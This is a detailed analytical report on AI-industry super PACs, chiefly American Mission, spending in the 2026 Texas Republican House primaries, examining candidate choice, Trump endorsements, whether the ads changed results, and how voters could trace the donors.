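Popular Information argues that the warning worked. Two months later, the network's first two ads promoted a Trump supporter and attacked a Democrat, as the White House would have wanted. The network's backers also had a strong reason to please Trump then. He had not yet signed his promised executive order against state AI laws, and a leaked draft drew on a policy memo by Andreessen Horowitz.

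The timing makes this plausible but is weak evidence about the wording of the Gober ad. Gober was already running as an ally of Trump, and most Republican ads mention the president, so American Mission would very likely have used the same message even if the White House had never complained. The complaint could more easily have influenced which races the network entered first.

Even that influence did not last long. According to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*, by mid-March the network had spent about $2.5 million supporting Democrats and $2.9 million supporting Republicans. It had also promised $5 million to Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor of Florida, reportedly to improve its relations with the White House. The pledge was a much more direct way to win the White House's favour than a line in a House ad, and it was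 more than twice what the network spent in Texas.

It doesn't seem to have satisfied Trump's allies either. At the end of March, Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, launched a rival group called Innovation Council Action to promote Trump's AI agenda. Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* reported that the group would support candidates who favour deregulation. Almost three months later, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record of any election spending by the group.

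## Who were the candidates, and why were they chosen?

All four candidates were running for open seats that a Republican was almost certain to win in November. Chris Gober, Jessica Steinmann and Jace Yarbrough are conservative lawyers whom President Trump endorsed. Tom Sell is an agriculture lobbyist who had the support of senior House Republicans but not of Trump. All four have spoken in favour of AI or the data centres it needs, though none appears to have publicly called for preemption, the network's main goal. Most of their opponents either agreed with them about AI or said little about it.

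### Open seats in safe districts

Texas has 38 seats in the US House. Ten of them were open in 2026, and 252 candidates were running, according to KACU's *Abraham Enriquez makes his first bid for office with TX-19 run* (2026).

American Mission spent money on the primaries for four seats, three of which were open because the incumbents were retiring. Michael McCaul was leaving the 10th district after eleven terms, Morgan Luttrell the 8th and Jodey Arrington the 19th. The 19th had last been open in 2016, according to *Abraham Enriquez (R) and Tom Sell (R) are running in the May* (2026), an article in Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections.

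The fourth seat, the 32nd, was open because of redistricting. Texas Republicans redrew the congressional map in August 2025, aiming to gain five seats, according to Fox 4's *Trump endorses Texas Gov. Greg Abbott for reelection* (2025). The old 32nd was a compact Dallas district with a Democratic advantage of 22 points. The new one runs from the Dallas suburbs into rural East Texas and has a Republican advantage of 17 points, by an Inside Elections estimate quoted in Ballotpedia's *Jace Yarbrough*. The Democratic incumbent, Julie Johnson, ran in the 33rd instead.

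In districts like these, the winner of the Republican primary usually goes to Congress. Arrington won at least 70% of the vote in every general election from 2016 to 2024, and Trump carried the 19th by 52 points in 2024, his widest margin in the state. The 10th is less Republican, but Trump would still have won it by 23 points under the new lines.

Far fewer people vote in a primary than in a general election. About 50,000 people voted in the Republican primary in the 8th district and 69,000 in the 32nd, though each district has roughly 750,000 residents. An outside group has to reach relatively few voters, and in an open seat it doesn't have to compete with an incumbent they already know. The winner may also hold the seat for a long time, as McCaul did.

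### Chris Gober, 10th district

Gober is an Austin lawyer who has spent most of his career working for Republicans, including the party's Senate campaign committee, Ted Cruz and the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton. He was chief lawyer for Elon Musk's America PAC and successfully defended its $1 million giveaways to swing-state voters when Philadelphia's district attorney sued.

Gober also has a business interest in AI. According to *Elon Musk's Lawyer Seeks Seat in Congress* (Dayen, 2026), he founded two advisory firms, Maven Advocacy Partners and Maven Defense Solutions, and values them at between $2 million and $10 million. Maven Advocacy Partners has lobbied for two companies that use AI to counter drones, a third that is developing small nuclear reactors to power data centres, and a fourth that stores energy for data centres. Maven Defense Solutions does not disclose its clients.

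Gober also had a connection to American Mission's donors. Joe Lonsdale, the Palantir co-founder, lives in the 10th district and gave Gober's campaign the legal maximum. The gift from Lonsdale Enterprises to American Mission probably paid for the group's first Gober ad.

Texas Republicans hired Gober's law firm, Lex Politica, to oversee the 2025 redistricting. Adam Kincaid, who drew the map, testified that Gober had made significant requests and that he had honoured "as many as I could". The new lines would bring the firm's office into the 10th district, and Dayen found that an apartment building where Gober owns a penthouse sits just inside the district's border. There is no public evidence that Gober asked for either building to be included. The new map also made the district about two points less Republican.

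When Gober entered the race in October 2025, his statement was about helping Trump beat the left. By 15 January 2026, when Ballotpedia copied his campaign website, the site had a section on American "AI dominance". He promised "smart investments in American AI infrastructure", but also said he would protect rural Texans from projects that raised electricity prices or drained local water supplies. He did not say who should regulate AI. Ballotpedia made the copy a month after American Mission's first payments, so it doesn't show what he was saying when the group chose him.

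After the primary, Gober told a local radio station that the government should consider incentives for people who develop defence technology. Dayen also writes that Gober appears to have helped SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, secure a 25-year tax exemption for a semiconductor factory in Grimes County, which is in the district. The evidence for this is thin, as it comes from one unnamed source who said that Gober had met a county official before the agreement.

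### Jessica Steinmann, 8th district

Steinmann ran the Justice Department's Office for Victims of Crime at the end of Trump's first term. She then led lawsuits for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank that Gober had helped build. She also used to work for Cruz, according to her campaign launch in The Gilmer Mirror, *Jessica Hart Steinmann, America First Conservative, Donald J. Trump and Ted Cruz* (2025).

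Ballotpedia's *Jessica Steinmann* includes a copy of her website from 20 November 2025, which covers the border, energy, elections and girls' sports, but not AI or cryptocurrency. When The Texas Tribune looked at the site after the primary, it had sections on both. She wanted to cut regulations to ensure American AI dominance over China, and to "keep crypto entrepreneurs here at home".

Steinmann must have added those sections during a period of about four months, and American Mission paid for her ad in the same period. If she added them before the payment, they may have been a signal to the industry. The Tribune reports that many candidates backed by AI super PACs show their support for the technology this way. If she added them afterwards, American Mission must have learned her views from somewhere else or assumed them.

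### Jace Yarbrough, 32nd district

Yarbrough is a lawyer and Air Force veteran who has fought vaccine mandates in court and co-founded a Christian school. He lost a Republican runoff for the state Senate in 2024.

His position on AI was public before American Mission made its payments on 4 March. On 11 February his website said that America must "beat China to the punch on AI investment and development" and encourage blockchain technology, which underlies cryptocurrencies. He had also filled in a questionnaire for the advocacy group Stand With Crypto, whose *TX Congressional District 32* rated him "very pro-crypto".

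After the first round, Yarbrough told the Tribune, "I see the AI race as critical for us to win", and called domestic energy production the key to winning it. He wanted to make permits easier for fossil fuel companies to get, partly so that AI companies would have enough power. That would help the AI industry, but it has little to do with whether Congress or the states should regulate AI.

### Tom Sell, 19th district

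Sell helped write the 2002 farm bill as an aide to Larry Combest, a Lubbock congressman who chaired the House Agriculture Committee. The two later founded a lobbying firm that represents farm interests. In a profile by Lubbock Lights, a local news site, Sell talked mostly about federal spending, and AI was not among his priorities.

Sell made his clearest statement on AI in an interview published on 26 February, eleven days before American Mission's first payment for him. KTTZ's *Tom Sell, Republican candidate for Congressional District 19* (2026) asked whether he was worried about the spread of data centres, after the state's agriculture commissioner had called for regulation. Sell called the district "kind of the epicenter of AI investment" and said the problems of growth were "always going to be better than the problems associated with stagnation". But he also said data centres must not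 raise household electricity bills or use up the region's water.

He said federal, state and local governments shared responsibility for this. He wanted to leave most water law to Texas. In written answers collected in Lubbock Lights' *Republishing candidate Q&A for runoff Republicans running to replace retiring Jodey Arrington*, he listed "data" among the industries he would promote and promised to remove costly regulations. These answers suggest he would be friendly to the industry, but he doesn't seem to have discussed safety rules for AI systems or whether federal law should override state law.

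### When did Trump endorse them?

American Mission's money followed Trump's endorsement in two of the four races:

| Candidate | Trump's endorsement | First payment by American Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Gober | By late December 2025 | 12 December 2025 |
| Steinmann | 16 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 |
| Yarbrough | 4 February 2026 | 4 March 2026 |
| Sell | None | 9 March 2026 |

Some accounts date Steinmann's endorsement to 17 February because of the time difference. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Backs Candidates in Multiple Texas Congressional Races* (2026) reported it at 2:26 a.m. UTC on the 17th, which was still the evening of the 16th in Texas. American Mission paid for her ad four days later. It may have waited to see whom Trump would choose, though it could have planned the ad earlier.

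Trump's endorsement of Gober is harder to date. Club for Growth PAC mentioned it when endorsing Gober about two weeks after American Mission's December ad, so it came before the two January payments, which made up two thirds of the money for Gober. American Mission probably bought the December ad before Trump's endorsement, because none of the lines that reporters quoted from the ad mentions an endorsement, which would have been a stronger selling point than anything in them.

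The Texas Tribune reported that Trump endorsed neither candidate in the runoff, while Governor Greg Abbott and Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick both supported Sell's opponent, Abraham Enriquez. American Mission's support for Sell shows that it was willing to oppose the state's leading Republicans, at least when Trump had not taken a side.

### Who else supported them?

House Republican leaders endorsed at least three of the four candidates. Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise endorsed Gober. Johnson and Majority Whip Tom Emmer endorsed Yarbrough, and Scalise and Emmer endorsed Sell. It is unclear whether the endorsements came before American Mission's payments.

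Gober also had backing from Cruz and Abbott, and he lent his campaign more than $1.6 million. Yarbrough had backing from Abbott, the activist group Turning Point Action, and the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hardline conservative members. Sell's other backers were mostly agricultural groups, including the Texas Farm Bureau's political fund and the state's main cattle associations.

Steinmann had the most help from business. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) endorsed her on 23 February, saying that she would reduce regulatory burdens. Defend American Jobs, a super PAC focused on cryptocurrency, spent $771,657 supporting her, according to Follow the Crypto's *Texas House District 8 election*. This was one and a half times as much as American Mission spent. Citation Needed put all outside spending in her favour at $1.74 million, so the crypto and AI groups together provided almost three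 quarters of it.

### What was American Mission looking for?

American Mission seems to have looked for AI-friendly candidates with strong party support who were running for open, safely Republican seats. Four cases are too few to prove this, and neither Gober nor Steinmann has a dated statement on AI from before the first payment. Nathaniel Moran, whom the group supported in the autumn, fits the pattern only partly. His seat was safe and he had Trump's endorsement, but he was already in Congress.

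Steinmann and Yarbrough both had Trump's endorsement, which made them likely winners. The group does not seem to have chosen the candidates with the most money. In the 8th district, Brett Jensen raised $2.86 million to Steinmann's $1.82 million. In the 32nd, Ryan Binkley and Paul Bondar had each taken in about $1.9 million by 11 February, while Yarbrough had only $425,000.

American Mission did not support every candidate Trump endorsed. Fox 26 Houston's *Trump launches flurry of endorsements en route to Texas visit* lists Mark Teixeira in the 21st district and Trever Nehls in the 22nd. Trump also endorsed Jon Bonck for an open, heavily Republican seat in the Houston area. American Mission spent nothing on any of them. It may have been less sure of their views on AI, or thought they didn't need the help.

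The network describes its candidates more narrowly, as people who understand the need for a national AI framework. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, similarly told the Tribune that AI groups were spending on candidates who already agreed with them, to "elect kindred spirits". But in public, American Mission's four candidates had mostly talked about China, energy and economic growth.

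Alex Mealer, whom the rival Public First network supported, came closest among Texas Republicans to the position of American Mission's network. In a statement to the Tribune, she called for clear and uniform national rules, with safeguards that still allowed innovation. She also wanted to help turn Trump's AI framework into law. That framework, which the White House released after the primary, urged Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". The two networks' candidates therefore differed less clearly on preempting state laws than on safeguards. Carlos De La Cruz, the other Republican whom Public First supported, wanted stronger security at AI labs and tighter export controls on chips.

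The Public First network has a more open way of learning candidates' views. Axios reported that the network was sending them a questionnaire on transparency, child protection, jobs, national security, whistleblowers and the balance between federal and state rules. American Mission may have asked similar questions privately.

American Mission may also have treated loyalty to Trump as a good enough guide to how a candidate would vote on AI. Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, the day before American Mission's first listed payment for Gober. A candidate who promised to support Trump's agenda would probably vote to preempt those laws if Trump asked. This would explain why American Mission could choose candidates who had said so little about AI regulation, but not why it chose them over other Trump supporters.

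### Did their opponents disagree about AI?

If the other Republicans held the same views, it made little difference to AI policy which of them won. The best evidence of their views is from the 19th district, where the partner stations KTTZ in Lubbock and KACU in Abilene asked several candidates about data centres before the first round.

Matt Smith, a roofing contractor and pastor, told KACU that AI needed federal regulation to stop "rogue, bad actors", but that America had to go "full throttle" to win the AI race. When the interviewer asked whether he meant regulation that wouldn't slow progress, he agreed. These views are at least as close to the network's position as anything Sell said.

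Jason Corley, a county commissioner, told KTTZ that data centres would bring well-paid jobs and enough tax revenue to lower everyone else's rates. He thought newer cooling systems had made their water use much less of a problem. He was not opposed to AI, but his hostility to lobbyists might have made him a less comfortable ally for an industry group than Sell.

Enriquez, Sell's opponent in the runoff, was more doubtful. In a February interview with KACU, he said he welcomed investment but was "cautiously a little nervous" about water and infrastructure, and had heard no plan for either. He wanted the federal government to help the state pay for both.

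During the runoff he took a stronger position. He told Regan in *Abraham Enriquez*, an episode of the podcast American Audacity, that he objected to "unregulated super PACs" promoting federal candidates to bring AI investment to Texas. He said these groups were in conflict with state legislators trying to protect the water supply, and that "the state should handle those conversations". He also objected to technology companies bringing in foreign workers for data centres.

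This is the clearest disagreement in the four races and may have made Sell's victory valuable to the network. But Enriquez was talking about data centres, not state safety rules for AI systems, and American Mission had already spent heavily against his interests. He had also made support for Trump central to his campaign, so he might have voted for preemption if Trump had wanted it.

The other districts offer less to compare. Jessica Karlsruher, one of Gober's main rivals, mentioned AI only as a technology the military had to keep up with, according to BallotReady's *Jessica Karlsruher*. In the 32nd, Binkley campaigned on the national debt and Bondar on getting taxpayers better value. They and Steinmann's main opponents left little public record on AI, so it is hard to tell whether American Mission was choosing between different views or just seeking early favor with the likely winners.

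## Did the spending change who won?

American Mission's ads probably did not decide who won any of the four seats. They may have changed one result by sparing Chris Gober a runoff. He avoided it by 939 votes, a margin small enough for advertising to account for. But he finished so far ahead of his rivals that he would very likely have won the runoff too.

### The results

| Candidate | Primary, 3 March | Runoff, 26 May | General election, 3 November |
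|---|---|---|---|
| Gober, 10th | 38,541 of 75,204 (51.2%) | None needed | 161,425 of 300,257 (53.8%) |
| Steinmann, 8th | 42,636 of 62,740 (68.0%) | None needed | 141,786 of 266,466 (53.2%) |
| Yarbrough, 32nd | 33,874 of 69,189 (49.0%) | Opponent withdrew | 142,877 of 277,669 (51.5%) |
| Sell, 19th | 31,447 of 77,794 (40.4%) | 32,239 of 50,171 (64.3%) | 154,079 of 221,753 (69.5%) |

The runoff count is from the Texas Secretary of State's *Election Results* (2026), and the final total is a few votes higher.

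Gober had nine opponents, and the closest, the property developer Ben Bius, won 14.0%. Jessica Steinmann's closest rival, Brett Jensen, took 12.6% even though he had withdrawn from the race. Jace Yarbrough fell 721 votes short of a majority, and the runner-up, Ryan Binkley, had 22%. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Binkley dropped out on 17 March, hours before the deadline, and backed Yarbrough. Tom Sell was the only one of the four who had to compete in a runoff.

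The general elections were closer than expected. Trump would have carried the 10th district by 23 points in 2024, but Gober won it by 7.5. Yarbrough won by only 2.9 points in a district Republicans had redrawn to be safe. Across Texas, Democratic candidates for the House received more votes than Republicans for the first time since 1992. Nathaniel Moran, whom American Mission supported in the autumn, won by 38 points.

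### Did the network back sure winners?

Three days after the primary, Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* argued that Leading the Future was "claiming sure-fire winners as its own", while the Public First network spent money on races where it might make a difference. All three of Public First's Texas candidates went to runoffs. Gober and Steinmann won outright, which according to Transformer showed that their races "were never close".

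American Mission's spending probably did not change Steinmann's result. She finished 11,266 votes above the 50% she needed to avoid a runoff, so American Mission would have had to win over about 18% of everyone who voted to make the difference. It paid for her ad after early voting had begun, and a cryptocurrency super PAC spent more on her than it did.

The argument is weaker for Gober, who won outright but came close to a runoff. He was never close to losing the nomination to Bius.

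The network's own claims of success deserve more suspicion. Fox News reported that the network had claimed victories in Texas and other states, and listed all four candidates as having won or advanced to a runoff. But American Mission paid for its Yarbrough and Sell ads only after the vote, so it can't have helped Sell reach the runoff and probably did nothing for Yarbrough's first-round result.

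### Gober's 939 votes

Gober received 38,541 of the 75,204 votes in his primary, 939 more than half. He needed a majority to avoid a runoff. If 939 of his supporters had voted for someone else, he would have had exactly half and faced one. An earlier count in Ballotpedia's *Texas' 10th Congressional District election, 2026 (March 3 Republican primary)* gives a margin of 936.

American Mission spent $747,550 supporting Gober, or $19.40 for each vote he received. If its ads won him exactly 939 votes, each of those votes cost $796. That is expensive, but the ads only had to change the minds of one voter in 80 (1.25%). If half of the voters saw them, they had to persuade one in 40 of those who did.

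The ads could also have helped by getting people to vote who would otherwise have stayed at home. That would have required reaching more people than changing the minds of those already voting, because each extra voter also raises the number of votes needed for a majority. Gober would have faced a runoff if 1,878 of his supporters had not voted.

American Mission's spending could plausibly have changed who won, since it paid for nearly half of the advertising on Gober's behalf, according to AdImpact's figures. None of his opponents could match this advertising. By 11 February, Gober's own campaign had spent $1.05 million, about ten times as much as the next highest, Jessica Karlsruher's.

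But 939 votes is so few that several of Gober's other backers could also have supplied them. Club for Growth said its super PACs had spent over $200,000 supporting Gober and telling voters about Trump's endorsement. That endorsement was probably worth far more than 1.25 points in a Republican primary, and Gober had lent his campaign more than $1.6 million. He may have needed all of this to win outright. He might also have replaced some of American Mission's ads with his own if the group had stayed out of the race.

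### What research says about political ads

Researchers have found that ads usually change few votes, but that they can matter more when voters know little about the candidates.

Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) combined 49 field experiments, including nine of their own. In a field experiment, a campaign contacts a randomly chosen group of voters but not others, and researchers compare the two groups. On average, contact had about zero effect on whom people voted for in general elections. Most voters could already use party labels to choose a candidate, and few were willing to vote for the other party.

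The November race in the 8th district is an example of how much the party label matters. Steinmann's Democratic opponent, Laura Jones, won 46.8% of the vote, though she had raised less than $30,000 by the end of September and Steinmann had raised nearly $2.4 million.

In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so party labels don't help voters choose between them. Kalla and Broockman found signs of persuasion in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, but their evidence there is more limited, and most of the experiments tested mail, phone calls and visits rather than television.

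*The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) describes 59 experiments run during the 2016 presidential campaign. In them, 34,000 people watched either one or more of 49 real campaign ads or an ad unrelated to politics. The campaign ads moved opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They moved voting intentions by about 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. The effects were about as small during the primaries as in the general election.

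An effect of 0.7 points would not have been enough to keep Gober out of a runoff. But the study probably understates what ads can do in a race like his. Almost everyone already had an opinion of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, while many voters in the 10th district had probably never heard of Gober. They may also have seen his ad many times. On the other hand, people in an experiment have to watch the ad, but television viewers can ignore it.

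*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) found that ads had much larger effects in races further down the ballot than in presidential ones, mostly because they persuaded people rather than raised turnout. The study covered elections from 2000 to 2018, from president down to state treasurer, and compared neighbouring counties that received different amounts of advertising because they were in different television markets. These were general elections, but the explanation, that voters know less about lesser-known candidates, should apply even more strongly to a primary for an open House seat.

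The best evidence on timing comes from an earlier Republican campaign in Texas. In January 2006, Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let Gerber, Gimpel, Green and colleagues randomize when and how heavily about $2 million of advertising ran in different parts of the state. They reported in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011) that the heaviest week of television advertising raised Perry's support by roughly five points, but that the gain had almost disappeared within a week or two.

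The timing matters for Gober because American Mission made its last payment on 21 January, almost four weeks before early voting opened. The payment dates don't show when the ads stopped running. If they stopped soon after the last payment, most of their effect had probably faded by the time people voted, but it could have lasted if the group had booked airtime into February. An early ad may also have had a more lasting benefit for an unknown candidate by making him look like the favourite, which could attract donors and endorsements.

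More recent work suggests that an ad's quality matters too. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt et al., 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which campaigns had tested 617 of their own ads on more than 500,000 people. Some ads worked noticeably better than others, and common theories about what makes an ad persuasive were poor at predicting which, so it is hard to judge from its script whether the "MAGA warrior" ad for Gober was persuasive.

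Together, these studies make an effect of 1.25 points believable but far from certain, so American Mission may well have saved Gober from a runoff.

### Would Gober have won a runoff?

Gober finished 28,034 votes ahead of Bius, and the other eight candidates received 26,156 votes combined. If 939 of Gober's voters had chosen other candidates, he would have faced a runoff. If the rest of his voters had then stayed with him, Bius would have needed every vote cast for the other candidates to tie.

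Runoffs can overturn a first-round result when the first round is close. In the Senate race, John Cornyn led Ken Paxton 42.0% to 40.5% in March, according to Ballotpedia, but lost the runoff by 28 points. Gober had a much larger lead over Bius, 37 points, and had Trump's endorsement.

Trump's other candidates for open seats show how much that was worth. The following table lists eight of them, with the AI networks' spending before the first round:

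| Candidate and district | AI network spending before 3 March | Share of the primary vote | How they won the nomination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trever Nehls, 22nd | None | 75.7% | Outright |
| Jessica Steinmann, 8th | American Mission | 68.0% | Outright |
| Mark Teixeira, 21st | None | 60.9% | Outright |
| Chris Gober, 10th | American Mission | 51.2% | Outright |
| Jace Yarbrough, 32nd | Probably none | 49.0% | Opponent withdrew |
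| Jon Bonck, 38th | None | Just under 47% | Runoff, with 65% |
| Alex Mealer, 9th | Public First network | 35.8% | Runoff, with 68% |
| Carlos De La Cruz, 35th | Public First network | 27.1% | Runoff, with 58% |

All eight became nominees, with or without money from an AI network. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Trump's preferred candidates also won outright in two Democratic-held seats in South Texas. The comparison is rough because the districts and opponents differed. Nehls, for example, had one opponent, while Teixeira had eleven. But Bonck's race is a useful guide to what would have happened to Gober without American Mission's help. Bonck, who had none, narrowly missed a majority in March and won his runoff by almost 30 points.

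A runoff could still have been unpleasant for the network, because Bius was campaigning against the network itself. In a survey for Ballotpedia, he called Gober "the chosen candidate for the tech billionaires" and wrote, "They intend to buy this seat with their $110 million super PAC." He said data centres were straining the Texas electricity grid and promised to defend the state's laws against a federal proposal to pre-empt them.

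Bius, the runner-up in the 10th, openly disagreed with the network about preemption. A runoff would have given him twelve more weeks to make AI money the main issue, and by 11 February he had spent only about $49,000 and still had almost $300,000. If American Mission's ads did prevent a runoff, they helped Gober avoid that argument and saved the network from paying for another campaign.

### Yarbrough and Sell

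Yarbrough's result suggests that narrowly missing a majority doesn't always hurt a candidate much. He fell short by about one percentage point, roughly as far below the threshold as Gober was above it, and became the nominee two weeks later.

American Mission's $129,367 for Yarbrough is unlikely to have scared Binkley out of the race. It could have contributed to his withdrawal, since the payments came almost two weeks earlier and a rich group joining a race can discourage an opponent. But Binkley was already 27 points behind a candidate endorsed by Trump, and by 11 February he had spent $1.65 million, about seven times as much as Yarbrough's campaign.

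American Mission had its largest share of the advertising in Sell's runoff. It paid for roughly 70% or more of the total, based on sums that The Texas Tribune reported in mid-May. Those sums mix different kinds of spending, so the share is approximate.

The ads seem unlikely to have decided the runoff, even with that imbalance and even though Sell's opponent, Abraham Enriquez, had the support of the governor and lieutenant governor. Sell won by 14,307 votes, so the ads would have had to win over at least 7,154 people who would otherwise have voted for Enriquez, or about 14% of everyone who voted. That is much more than the research would lead one to expect, particularly from ads that American Mission paid for eleven weeks before the vote.

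Sell was also well ahead before the group got involved. Counting only the votes for him and Enriquez, he won 68% in the first round in March and 64% in the runoff, so he lost a little ground after American Mission started advertising. He received about 800 more votes in the runoff than in March, while Enriquez gained about 3,300. Different people vote in runoffs, so this does not show that the ads failed, but there was no visible surge toward Sell that they could have caused.

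Sell did not depend on American Mission's money either. His campaign still had $670,805 in the bank on 26 April, a month before the runoff, and could have bought more advertising if the group had bought none. The group's spending may mainly have saved Sell money.

The March race for second place was closer. Enriquez beat Matt Smith by 186 votes and advanced to the runoff against Sell. Smith had called for AI regulation that would not slow progress, while Enriquez went on to attack super PACs that wanted AI investment in Texas. Enriquez's second-place finish made the runoff a disagreement about American Mission's own industry, but American Mission had no part in that result.

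### The Public First network's candidates

The Public First network chose closer races, as Transformer argued. All three of its Texas candidates won their runoffs, but two lost in November.

De La Cruz had the hardest primary. He came second in March, more than five points behind John Lujan, then beat him in the runoff by 18,827 votes to 13,837. He would have lost if about 2,500 of his voters, 7.6% of everyone who voted in the runoff, had switched to Lujan. Defending Our Values spent $1.49 million supporting him over the whole contest, twice what American Mission spent on Gober. He also had Trump's endorsement, which the group's ads publicised, so the effects of the endorsement and the ads are hard to separate.

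Mealer led Briscoe Cain by less than five points in March and beat him by 37 in the runoff. Defending Our Values was only one of several groups that contributed to a very one-sided campaign. The Texas Tribune reported that by mid-May, outside groups supporting Mealer had paid for more than 99% of the television, digital and radio advertising in the runoff. The Club for Growth and a group tied to it had spent over $1.1 million on the race. Mealer had also overtaken Cain in polls before Defending Our Values made its first payment. She trailed him by 21 points in one poll in October 2025 and led in two in early February.

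Colin Allred's runoff against Julie Johnson was the closest involving either network's candidates. He won by 11,307 votes to 9,663, so Johnson would have won if about 820 of his voters, or 3.9% of everyone who voted, had switched to her. Jobs and Democracy spent about $400,000 supporting him. But voters already knew Allred well as a former congressman and the party's 2024 Senate nominee, and ads usually have less effect when a candidate is well known.

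In November, Allred won a safely Democratic seat. Mealer lost to Leticia Gutierrez by 15 points in a district where Trump won 59.5% of the vote two years earlier. De La Cruz lost to Johnny Garcia in a district that Trump would have carried by ten points. About 86% of the Public First network's money in Texas went to races where its candidate did not reach Congress.

These losses do not show that its ads were worse than American Mission's. Republicans did badly across the state, and the 9th and 35th were less secure than they had looked when the map was drawn. The 10th and 32nd also swung heavily towards the Democrats, but Gober and Yarbrough started with enough of an advantage to win.

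### Why win rates say little about influence

All four candidates American Mission supported in the Texas primaries won, compared with one of the three the Public First network supported. These results are a poor measure of what either group achieved, because a group that picks likely winners will have a good record even if its ads do nothing.

If each of four candidates has a 95% chance of winning without help, a group that supports all four has an 81% chance of a perfect record even if its spending has no effect. If each candidate had a 50% chance, the figure would be 6%, and a perfect record would be much stronger evidence that the spending helped.

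A group can also win a smaller share of its races than another group and still have more influence on who wins. In a hypothetical example, one group raises four candidates' chances of winning from 95% to 98%, which adds about 0.12 seats on average. Another raises three candidates' chances from 30% to 45%, which adds 0.45 seats, almost four times as much, even though it would usually lose most of its races. American Mission's Texas races were closer to the first case, and the Public First network's primaries were closer to the second.

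Testing whether the ads changed a result would require comparing it with what would have happened without them. The networks could do this by withholding ads from some randomly chosen areas, as Perry's campaign did in 2006, but neither appears to have published such an experiment. A perfect record can still be useful publicity for the network. Transformer pointed out that early wins sound impressive to people who don't follow Texas politics closely, and serve as a warning to candidates who have not yet taken a position on AI.

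## How much can a voter find out about who made and paid for the ads?

Before the March primary, a Texas voter could learn from public records who had funded American Mission's ads, but not who had made them. The group named its 2025 donors on 30 January 2026, more than a month before the vote. But it reported paying all its ad money to one company, Summit Ridge Media Group LLC, which has no website and no known clients outside the Leading the Future network. Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC in May that this illegally hid the firms that did the work, but the FEC had too few members to investigate.

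| What a voter might want to know | Where to look | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Which group ran the ad | The ad itself | Immediately |
| What the group paid, and for which candidate | 24/48-hour report | Usually within two days of the ad's release |
| Who funded the group in 2025 | Year-end reports of American Mission and Leading the Future | 30 January 2026 |
| Who gave money in February 2026 | Monthly reports | About 20 March 2026 |
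| Who made the ads and bought the airtime | Not in the FEC filings | Not yet public |
| Who funds Build American AI | No public record | No deadline, because nonprofits can keep donors private |

### The ad and the first reports

Federal rules require a super PAC's television ad to show the group's name and an address, phone number or website, and to state that no candidate authorised it. A voice must also say that the group is responsible for the content. The ad does not have to name the group's donors. Someone watching the Gober ad would have learned that American Mission paid for it, but not that AI investors funded the group.

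Two law scholars argue in *Don't Trust The Name On The PAC* (Techdirt, 2026) that political committees get some of their influence from their names. "American Mission" sounds patriotic and could belong to almost any conservative cause.

Online ads are easier to find again than television ads. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found the "MAGA warrior" ad for Gober in Google's public archive of political advertising. The archive lists the ad under American Mission, but a voter would still need the FEC's records to learn about the group's donors.

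The 24/48-hour reports don't name donors either. In a typical one, filed on 3 April for a Georgia race, American Mission reported a $250,000 payment made on 31 March for ads that reached the public on 2 April. The report lists the candidate, the purpose ("media placement / text messages") and the company paid. The treasurer also certifies, under penalty of perjury, that the group did not coordinate the spending with a candidate.

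### When the donors became public

Super PACs name their donors only in their regular reports. American Mission paid for its first Gober ad on 12 December 2025 but first reported its donors seven weeks later, after it had made all its payments for him. A voter who remembered the ad then had 18 days to look up the donors before early voting opened on 17 February. American Mission's 2025 donors were on record before it paid for any ads for the other three candidates.

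A voter would have needed two reports to find out who paid for the ads. American Mission's year-end report listed Leading the Future and Lonsdale Enterprises as its donors. Leading the Future, which gave the larger sum, listed its own donors in a report filed the same day. Some of those names are a little hard to recognise. Andreessen Horowitz appears as A16Z Capital Management, with its two founders on the next page, and Perplexity appears as Perplex AI Inc. Greg Brockman's entry is clearer because it gives his job at OpenAI.

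Money that arrived in 2026 took longer to be disclosed. American Mission was filing monthly by April, and monthly reports are due on the 20th of the following month. On that schedule, Leading the Future's $5 million transfer of 24 February became public around 20 March, 17 days after the primary.

That delay made little difference in Texas. American Mission had received $5.25 million by the end of 2025 and had spent less than $3 million in total by 11 March, when it made its last payment for Sell. The money it disclosed in January was therefore enough to pay for the ads for all four candidates.

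Most voters never read FEC filings, and those who knew about the donors had probably learned of them from the news. Reporters had named Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz as backers of Leading the Future since 2025. But readers still had to connect that network with American Mission, which appeared in far fewer headlines.

### Where the trail ends

Voters could trace almost all of the money behind American Mission's Texas ads, because it came from a super PAC whose own donors are on record. They can't trace money past a nonprofit such as Build American AI, which has paid lifestyle influencers to promote the American AI industry, according to a Wired report cited by Campaign Legal Center. The influencers' followers have no public record showing who supplied that money.

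American Mission disclosed more about its donors than the rival Public First network did. Koltai found that Public First Action, a nonprofit, had given $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy and $1 million to Public First PAC. A Texan who looked up the ads for Carlos De La Cruz could have traced the money through Defending Our Values to Public First Action, but not to the nonprofit's donors.

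Anthropic has announced its gifts to Public First Action, which totaled $40 million by November. But Sledge reports that the company gave money to a nonprofit linked to the network on the condition that it not be spent on elections. The filings do not show whether that condition covered all of Anthropic's gifts. If it did, other donors must have paid for the Texas ads. Otherwise, Anthropic may have paid for much of the advertising.

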